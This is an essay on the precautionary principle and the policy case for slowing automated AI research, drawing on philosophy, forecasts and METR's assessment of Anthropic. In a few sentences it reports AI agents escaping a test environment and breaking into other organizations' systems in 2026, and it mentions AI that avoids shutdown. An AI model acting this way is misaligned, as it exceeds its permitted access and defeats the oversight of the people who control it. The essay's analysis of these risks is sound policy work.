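The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the principle. In Regulation's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he described a continuum that starts with weak versions "to which no reasonable person could object", and he has since called such versions trivial. People do break the weak version in practice, though. Zoe Lofgren's letter against SB 1047 relied partly on the lack of evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, which is close to the argument that Rio rules out. (It is only close, because she also pointed out that the bill's safety tests didn't exist yet, and a measure that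 can't work isn't cost-effective.)

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law and obliges states to regulate the risk that AI causes human extinction. It quotes Vanuatu's ambassador, who explained in the 1991 climate negotiations, when the science was less settled, why small island states couldn't wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The paper applies the same reasoning to AI.

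That is a bold reading of the law, as their own citations show. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found, in a case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues accept that a reversed burden lacks sufficient international support, but they still want one for AI, which would keep every product off the market until people fully understand its potential adverse effects. That is a higher standard than drug companies have to meet, and it would not cover models that a company uses only for its own research. A government can adopt any version of the principle as policy, but it probably can't claim that international law requires that version.

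### How the strong version forbids everything

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein takes the strong version to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. His objection applies to AI research as follows:

1. Automated AI research might produce systems that nobody can control. The evidence is incomplete, but the rule doesn't ask for complete evidence. The government must therefore stop the research.
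2. Stopping the research might also kill people. It could delay medical treatments, hand the lead to a less careful developer, or bring two nuclear powers into conflict over enforcement. The evidence for these dangers is incomplete as well, so the government must not stop the research.
3. The government has to do one or the other, and the rule forbids both.

People who apply the strong version rarely notice that it would ban both the companies' research and government interference with that research. They look for danger only in the activity they already worry about, so they conclude that the rule bans only that one.

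The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006. He set out conditions that any reasonable way of choosing should satisfy and proved that the precautionary principle, as he formalized it, conflicts with them. One is an Archimedean condition, which means roughly that a small enough increase in the chance of disaster can always be offset by a benefit elsewhere. A government that always prefers the option with the lower chance of catastrophe violates this condition, because it would give up every benefit of AI, however large, to reduce that chance from 1 in a billion to 1 in 2 billion.

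Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputed three of Peterson's premises. He rejected the Archimedean condition, for instance, because some outcomes may not be comparable on a single scale. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the logic of the proof and that each of his objections could be answered. Boyer-Kassem repeated his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). So the proof stands, but they disagree about whether enough benefit can always make up for a little more risk of catastrophe. That is largely a question of values, which can't be settled by a proof.

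Sunstein's objection is the more damaging of the two for AI policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the economist Alan Randall, gives the usual defence, that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution and found that in many of them governments had not regulated at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly minor and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. He found that harmful delay was much more common than excessive precaution.

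This history is a fair reason to expect governments to act too late on AI. But a limit on AI research would cost far more than a warning label, and it might fail unless rival governments joined in. The risks of acting and of waiting are closer to balanced than they were for asbestos, so a government can't apply the Wingspread wording to AI unchanged.

### Gardiner's conditions for worst-case reasoning

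Stephen Gardiner (2006) tried to repair the strong version by keeping its response but limiting the cases in which it applies. He based his version on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example in a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet. Option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should take B, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of getting shot. Gardiner took most of his conditions for reasoning this way from the political philosopher John Rawls:

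- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The threat is realistic.

AI research automation probably meets the condition about probabilities. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a sound theory to work from. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates. Gardiner's reasoning also starts from a lack of reliable probabilities, but it can lead to the opposite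 policy. The law professor Matthew Tokson reaches that policy in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), where he argues that substantial but unquantifiable risks of catastrophe call for a maximin approach. Showing that the estimates are unreliable is therefore not enough to justify continuing with automation.

However, people can overstate their ignorance of the probabilities. Sunstein distinguishes complete uncertainty from cases in which people can at least agree on a range, such as 1% to 5%. If officials can agree on a range for AI, they have less need for maximin.

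Human extinction and a permanent loss of control are clearly unacceptable outcomes, so continuing at full speed meets that condition if those outcomes are realistic. But the cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum. A halt by the United States alone might not do so, because developers elsewhere could continue and cause the same disaster a little later. A slowdown that the main AI powers agreed on and could verify would come closer to guaranteeing that minimum.

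The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Gardiner thought that action on climate change met it because the economy could bear the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein finds that implausible even for climate change, and writes that removing AI's worst cases would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". In the shooting example, suppose option A offers a cure for your dying child instead of $100. Option B is no longer the obvious choice, although the bullet is just as bad and the probabilities are just as unknown. Many advocates of faster AI development think its potential gains are similarly hard to give up.

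The longer a slowdown lasts, the more society loses. If AI research resumes after a year, society mainly loses a year of the benefits, although people who die that year waiting for a treatment never receive them. Under a permanent ban, society loses all the benefits. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a short or partial slowdown much better than an indefinite ban, but they may not support even that if the losses from delay are large enough.

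The economist Jonathan Aldred offers another way to meet the condition, which is to hold that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A government that believed this about extinction could ignore the size of AI's benefits. But that belief would also justify giving up almost anything for a tiny reduction in the risk, which is the preference that Peterson's Archimedean condition rules out.

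The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging whether a threat is realistic by factors such as precedent, analogy and how well the hypothesis fits with what scientists already know. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies in 2026. These early steps in the feared sequence are some evidence that a loss of control is realistic, but they don't show that it would end in catastrophe. Some caution is warranted in making this judgment, because Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for his principle, and Sunstein calls that example badly out of date.

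### Steel's proportionality test

Steel (2014) proposes the other main repair, which requires the harm, the evidence and the response to be in proportion to one another. His consistency test rules out any version of the principle that also recommends against the precaution it recommends. His efficiency test requires the government to choose the least burdensome precaution that passes the first test. Steel would first specify the harm to be avoided, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent results.

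Suppose the harm is an AI catastrophe that kills millions of people, and the government starts with the lowest standard, which is that nobody can rule the harm out. A national ban on automated research fails the consistency test at this standard. Nobody can rule out that automated research will cause such a catastrophe, which seems to justify the ban, but nobody can rule out that the ban would cause one too, by leaving the field to less careful developers.

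The government might then require a credible mechanism and some observations that support its main steps. Automated research arguably still qualifies as a danger, and perhaps a national ban does too, because foreign developers have strong reasons to continue. It is much harder to describe a credible route from a verified international slowdown to millions of deaths, so the principle probably permits that policy. It clearly permits incident reporting. Efficiency then favours reporting over a slowdown, but only if reporting would be enough to prevent the harm. It might not be if capabilities were improving faster than anyone could act on the reports.

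Other officials could reach different answers on the same facts, but the test moves the argument from "slowing AI" in general to particular policies, where it is easier to make progress. Anyone who dislikes a precaution can invent a disaster that it might cause, so to prevent abuse of the test, opponents of a limit have to meet the same standard of evidence as its supporters.

Randall adds that a response needs less evidence to justify it if it will produce evidence about the threat. This fits Casper and his co-authors' distinction between process rules and substantive rules. A process rule such as a reporting duty needs only a modest case, while a substantive rule such as a cap on automated research needs a considerably stronger one.

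### The charge of Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should live as if God exists, because a mistaken believer loses little compared with the eternity of happiness that a mistaken unbeliever loses. Critics say that precaution about AI relies on the same trick of letting a large enough loss override everything else, even if its probability is tiny. In Pluralistic (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow recalled hearing the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio insist that the mere possibility of harmful superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to act. This struck Doctorow as "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager".

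Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens you with some enormous harm if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but if you decide by multiplying the harm by its tiny probability, the stranger can always name a harm large enough to make you hand it over. A government that reasoned this way would let whoever described the worst harm dictate its policy.

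The standard reply is that the probabilities in the AI debate are not nearly that small. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, accepts that the mugging problem is real but thinks it has little to do with AI, because many experts' estimates of disaster are "very far from tiny". According to Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people can reason reasonably well about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but struggle around 1 in a billion. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that 1 in 10 billion is reasonably Pascalian and denies that 1 in 1,000 is.

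This reply seems right about the size of the numbers, but a high probability estimate can still have no basis. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would take them seriously if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. That probability is too high to be called Pascalian, but nobody should act on it. Tokson answers that AI estimates have some basis, because forecasters can break the scenario into steps with precedents, such as machines outperforming people at particular tasks, AI systems pursuing the wrong goal, and more capable species wiping out others. They can then multiply the probabilities of the steps.

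Breaking the probability into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't produce a precise estimate. Suppose reasonable people put the probability of each of three steps anywhere between 10% and 50%, given that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of all three then ranges from 0.1% to 12.5%. Even the low figure is far above the Pascalian range, so the precedents help Tokson answer the charge that the argument is a Pascalian wager, provided that people accept 10% as a minimum for each step. A sceptic who thinks one of the steps is close to impossible won't accept that minimum.

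### What a plausibility threshold needs

Price also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who should carry the burden of proof. Price puts it on anyone who wants to set the danger aside, because we could lose everything if they are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom, because a democratic government owes its citizens a justification they can accept. These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a fairly weak case can be enough to justify investigating a danger and preparing for it, while a ban on research needs a stronger one.

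Price goes further and uses aviation as a very rough guide to acceptable risk. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. He treats this as an upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that threatened the whole species. The figure illustrates his point about high stakes, but it would be a poor legal threshold because AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight, and no one could show that a slowdown had less than a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a catastrophe either.

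A workable threshold would need a lower bound on the probability of harm, supported by a mechanism and observations. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which discusses Pascal's mugging and extinction risks from physics experiments, adds two requirements. The first is an upper bound on the harm, which prevents anyone from winning the argument by claiming that ever more future lives are at stake. The second is a search for rival dangers whose probability multiplied by harm is similar or higher. Pascal's wager fails partly because it ignores rivals, such as a different god who might punish people for taking the wager. For AI, the obvious rivals are the catastrophes that a slowdown might cause.

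The government should also apply the threshold to the reduction in risk that its policy would achieve. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a slowdown would remove a tenth of it. The policy then reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500, which is still far too large to resemble Pascal's wager. If the slowdown would remove only a hundred-millionth of the risk, the reduction would be 1 in 5 billion, and the comparison to Pascal's wager would be fair even though the risk of catastrophe was still 2%.

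### The case for putting innovation first

Supporters of rapid development have their own principles. Under permissionless innovation, a phrase associated with the policy analyst Adam Thierer, people may try new technologies by default and regulators step in when harm appears. The innovation principle is looser. In its mild form, lawmakers have to consider how a proposed rule would affect innovation. In its stronger form, they start by assuming that most inventions do more good than harm and that society can correct most of the harm afterwards.

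The best argument for these principles is that users and companies have to learn how a general-purpose technology goes wrong by trying it, since nobody can predict all the ways it will. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulation based on managing known risks can't prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses of AI to general ones. Safety also depends on innovation, because many inventions that now protect people required someone to take a risk.

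The harm done by too much caution is also easy to miss. A patient who dies because a treatment arrived two years late will probably never know that AI could have found it sooner, and can't complain to a legislator the way the victim of an AI accident can. Politicians may therefore hear much more about the harm done by new technology than about the harm from its absence.

Worst-case reasoning can even support continuing rather than slowing down. Sunstein points out that if two options have roughly equal downsides, a government should take the one with a vastly better upside. Someone who thinks slowing AI is about as dangerous as continuing, and expects enormous benefits from continuing, has a good reason to continue.

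The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, wants to postpone any regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. He says that large benefits from AI are certain but that there is no consensus about the danger. The Rio Declaration was written against this position. Waiting only works if regulators learn enough in time, and they may not learn very much if companies keep most of the evidence to themselves.

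Learning by trial and error also works only if people survive the errors and have time to correct them. Most products meet that condition, but a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next before anyone has understood the last may not. Putting innovation first is therefore a sensible default for most uses of AI but a weaker one for automating AI research. Howell's preference for rules about particular uses doesn't count against limiting this automation, because AI research is a particular use.

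Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments compromise by choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on their essay that the policies should then also do some good if the risk is high. That addition makes the compromise hard to satisfy. Whistleblower protection imposes a small enough burden to be acceptable if the risk is negligible, but it may do too little if the risk is high, while a strict cap on research has the opposite problem.

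### A procedure for choosing a version

A government can choose a version in five steps:

1. Describe the response precisely, including who it binds, how long it lasts and whether other countries will join. "Slow AI down" is too vague to test.
2. Name the harm that the response is supposed to prevent, and the worst harm that the response might itself cause.
3. Set one standard of evidence for both harms. It can be low if the response is cheap, reversible and likely to produce more evidence, and should be higher otherwise.
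4. Drop the response if the same standard would forbid it, and try a narrower one.
5. Use the weak version for cheap measures. For a costly limit on research, check Gardiner's four conditions. If only the one about gains fails, the principle can't decide the case, and the government has to compare the costs of slowing with the risks of continuing.

The weak version is enough to justify most reporting and testing rules. There is a reasonable case that a temporary slowdown with international support meets Gardiner's conditions, depending on how much would be lost by delaying. The case that an indefinite national ban meets them is poor, since it gives up the most for the smallest guarantee.

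Officials should be suspicious of a version of the precautionary principle that would forbid every available option, including doing nothing, or that would never change a decision. They should also be suspicious if its recommendation changes when the same policy is described differently, for example as "delaying cures" instead of "preventing accidents". Other warning signs are that anyone could trigger it with a sufficiently frightening story, or that officials applying it can't name any evidence that would make them lift a restriction.

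## Reading the disagreement among experts

Most officials can't judge for themselves whether a danger is realistic or whether a slowdown would reduce it, so they have to rely on experts. The experts disagree, but they are often answering different questions:

- When will AI systems do nearly all AI research?
- Will capabilities then improve faster?
- Would faster improvement be dangerous?
- Would slowing it down help?

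Someone can expect AI to automate AI research and still reject the conclusions usually drawn from that. A chip designer might think that AI will do nearly all AI research by 2030, but that scarce chips will hold progress to today's pace, that even a faster pace would help defenders as much as attackers, and that an American slowdown would only let Chinese companies catch up. A headline that "most experts expect AI to automate AI research" would put her in the same group as people who want the research stopped.

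METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

### How soon AI could do nearly all AI research

In its August 2026 assessment, IFP cited a METR forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. One METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, produced the forecast in about 15 hours and published it in February as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

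In Kwa's model, AI does a fraction *f* of research tasks almost instantly and people do the rest. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, so 50% automation doubles its speed and 99% multiplies it by 100. Faster research makes the software more efficient, which raises *f* again, though *f* never quite reaches 100%.

Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses, and some of the ranges are enormous. To go from 50% to 73% automation, AI might need 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software). By the same formula, going from 50% to 99% would take between a thousand and 240 million times as much. But effective compute in the model starts out growing about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes under three years and a 240-million-fold increase about seven and a half. So if that growth continues, the date depends less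 on the guesses than one might expect. Kwa puts little weight on the exact year, but thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Others expect it sooner. Sam Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for a true automated researcher by March 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones working without AI. Until November, the group member who expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

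The best evidence against such early dates comes from inside the companies. Forecasters often extrapolate from time horizons, which measure the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons implied by benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. According to IFP, horizons double roughly every seven months, so a 33-fold gap is about three years of progress. If real work lagged behind the benchmarks by a constant three years, a forecast of 2027 would move to 2030. Naam also found that the gap is widening, which would make the date later still.

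### Whether automation is speeding up progress

In August, IFP had two measurements that seemed to conflict. Anthropic's benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend than their predecessors, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent speed-up. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one capability score. Anthropic copied this method but added more tests, most of them private, and the resulting scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*.

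METR's November assessment of Anthropic is newer and more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When they included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. They also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 implies that AI alone sped up progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

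Part of the difference from Epoch's result may come from models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. Including Anthropic's internal models makes the single-jump explanation hard to believe.

Even if the speed-up is real, AI may not have caused it. In November, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem step by step before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up like this in 2024, but it did in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit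 from reasoning training a year later, in which case the speed-up might not happen again.

This is a good objection, and METR partly concedes it, since its staff think other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Their reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace are in the redacted evidence, so outsiders can't check them.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had published his company's record in November and suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it doesn't affect this measure. A clear acceleration in the loss trend would therefore count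 against nostalgebraist's explanation, though a steady trend wouldn't prove it, because AI might be speeding up only the later training.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what it would mean if AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so 2 to 3 times the output takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the doubling would take about 10 times the labor.

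Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times, but this is weak support. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it warned that people find it difficult to answer such surveys accurately. METR's staff also said they wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were only 1.3 times. Cotra's method would then give a labor multiple of a little over 2, before the adjustment for harder discoveries.

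The larger fear is that the speed-up will compound. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions. Those copies may or may not have enough computing power for their experiments. Even the employees who signed the July letter wrote that it was hard to predict how much research would accelerate.

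A speed-up at Anthropic now looks likely. It is less clear that AI caused most of it, and the claim that it will compound is still an extrapolation.

### Whether faster progress is dangerous and slowing it would help

IFP describes two ways automation could add to the danger. It could bring risks sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and it could reduce people's oversight of the research. The first matters most where attackers gain more from new capabilities than defenders do. IFP's researchers suspect that biology is such a field, because people can't patch human bodies the way they patch software. They accept that nobody can tell much about the size of these risks from existing evidence.

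In summer 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organizations' systems. These incidents show that developers can't reliably control the agents they already have, but they don't show that faster research would make such failures catastrophic.

There is even less evidence on whether slowing would help, because nobody has tried it across the industry. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone could make either argument and still think the technology is dangerous, which is one reason not to count everyone who opposes a slowdown as a sceptic about risk.

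### What researchers say when someone asks them

The largest survey with a question about a feedback loop in AI research is already three years old. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Roughly half thought it had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. The median researcher also gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

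In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that a self-improving loop was possible but disagreed about when it might happen and what to do about it. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Nearly all favored more transparency, but they split over fixed "red lines". The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, but it shows that researchers who share a worry can want quite different policies.

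Field tried to explain the disagreement in an earlier survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts tended to fall into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may make experts less worried, but the link could also run in the other direction, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to look up the arguments for worrying.

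*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That combined figure is hard to use because it would include both someone who wants a six-month delay and someone who wants a permanent ban. Wording matters in public polls too. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026, each worded differently, in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

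In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to find out whether argument changes people's opinions about catastrophic risks. About half of the 169 participants were experts on such risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. They worked in teams for months and earned rewards for persuading each other. The debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups on AI. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

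The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and published the results in 2024. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the other group's was 0.12%. The two groups understood each other's arguments and agreed about much of what would happen by 2030. The organizers looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would bring the groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected that learning the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

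But the sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing a very bad outcome for humanity within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group, so much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics expected change to come slowly, with plenty of opportunity to correct mistakes. Recent evidence on the speed of AI progress should make that expectation a little harder to believe.

### What a good forecasting record proves

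In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

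People who worry about AI also underestimated progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Officials should therefore give less weight to anyone who says automation is decades away, and somewhat more to company leaders' forecasts of speed. They shouldn't conclude that those leaders are also right about danger, because a forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that very capable AI arrives with the chance that it then causes one, and Todd's scoring is evidence only about the first.

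Suppose a superforecaster gave very capable AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it did, for an overall risk of 0.4%. If the superforecaster now accepts having badly underestimated the speed of AI progress and raises the 20% to 90%, the overall risk becomes 1.8%. That is a large increase, but still far below the estimate of someone who thinks such an AI would have a 30% chance of killing everyone. The superforecaster's mistake about speed doesn't show which of them is right about the chance of extinction once such an AI exists.

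The institute checked this in 2025 by scoring the short-term predictions from its tournament. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. But participants' short-term accuracy was not clearly related to how much long-term danger they expected, and the more accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction as much as the rest.

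### Whether risk estimates may guide policy

Results like these give some support to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable for policy. In their view, forecasters have neither past cases nor a sound theory to go on, so they must rely on personal judgment, and attaching a number to that judgment gives it no more authority. They add that it would be almost impossible to tell good forecasters of rare catastrophes from bad ones, because the catastrophe usually won't happen whether a forecaster put its chance at 0.1% or 5%.

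Cotra is much more worried about AI but partly agrees. In a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because strict rules protect people from biased judges. Strict rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, but scientists took about another eighty years to reach a consensus. Still, Cotra thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules.

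Cotra objects that AI may advance too fast for the usual process. In 2025 METR published a randomized trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study newer tools, the design stopped working because some participants didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI and dropped out or changed what they worked on. By the time researchers have measured one generation of tools, developers are using another. Cotra still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support technical standards, because fast progress also produces evidence quickly.

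Others reply that doing nothing also relies on an estimate of the risk. A government that lets automation continue because nobody can calculate the risk is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that only restrictions need justification is a fair answer when the proposal is a ban, but a weaker one when it is a reporting duty, which restricts people very little.

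The unreliability of the estimates is a good reason to reject a rule that depends on whether the risk is 3% or 4%, but not to ignore the danger. A policy can make sense across a wide range of probabilities, and there are ways to calculate with such ranges.

### Disagreement as a reason to wait or to worry

One common response to divided experts is to wait until they agree. This makes sense when evidence that would settle the matter is on its way and little can go wrong before it arrives. The institute's 2024 results are discouraging on the first condition, since even a good crux would have closed only a small part of the gap. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a 2025 expert workshop at CSET, the Georgetown research center, sets out the assumptions behind each side's expectations about automated research and identifies what new evidence could help. A government that wants to wait could at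 least fund the collection of that evidence and set a date for reviewing it.

The opposite response is to treat the disagreement itself as a warning. "But experts don't all agree about the risks!", a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, describes lack of consensus as a sign of an immature technical field. Of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. Immaturity usually makes a technology safer. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter couldn't have built a nuclear bomb, which requires detailed understanding. But AI companies train their systems instead of designing them part by part, so they can make a system more powerful without knowing how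 it works.

The point about training is strong, and it explains why engineers' disagreement about AI should worry people more than physicists' disagreement in 1900. The argument from disagreement is weaker. Experts in mature fields also argue for decades about complicated consequences, as economists do about minimum wages. Much of the dispute over AI concerns such consequences, including how quickly institutions would respond and whether rival states would cooperate. Three prizewinners are also too few to show much about a field.

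Disagreement among experts makes extreme confidence hard to justify, whether someone puts the chance of catastrophe below one in a million or considers catastrophe nearly certain. The disagreement by itself does not establish how large the risk is.

### Discounting for interest

The people who know most about automated AI research tend to have money or careers at stake. Executives who warn about AI also sell it, and a warning can advertise how powerful their product is. It might also lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But it can also frighten investors and lead to restrictions on the company's own work.

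Officials can weigh an expert's statement by asking how likely the expert would be to make it if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious. An executive would warn about it 80% of the time if it were serious and 40% of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract attention. Hearing the warning should raise the official's estimate to about 33%. If an independent scientist would warn 80% of the time when the danger was serious but only 10% of the time when it wasn't, the same warning should raise the estimate to about 67%. If the executive would be equally likely to give the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 20%.

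A company can have reasons both to understate and to overstate how much AI speeds up its work. The risk report that Anthropic published in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2, and that the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at roughly a doubling due to AI, so the company had a reason to stay under it. It was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to look fast. The public statement may well have been honest, but it conveyed less of the uncertainty than the private one.

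Critics of regulation have stakes as well. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. People who warn about AI professionally also have interests at stake. Safety organizations raise money from people who fear AI, authors sell books about its dangers, and an evaluator that offends a company may lose its access.

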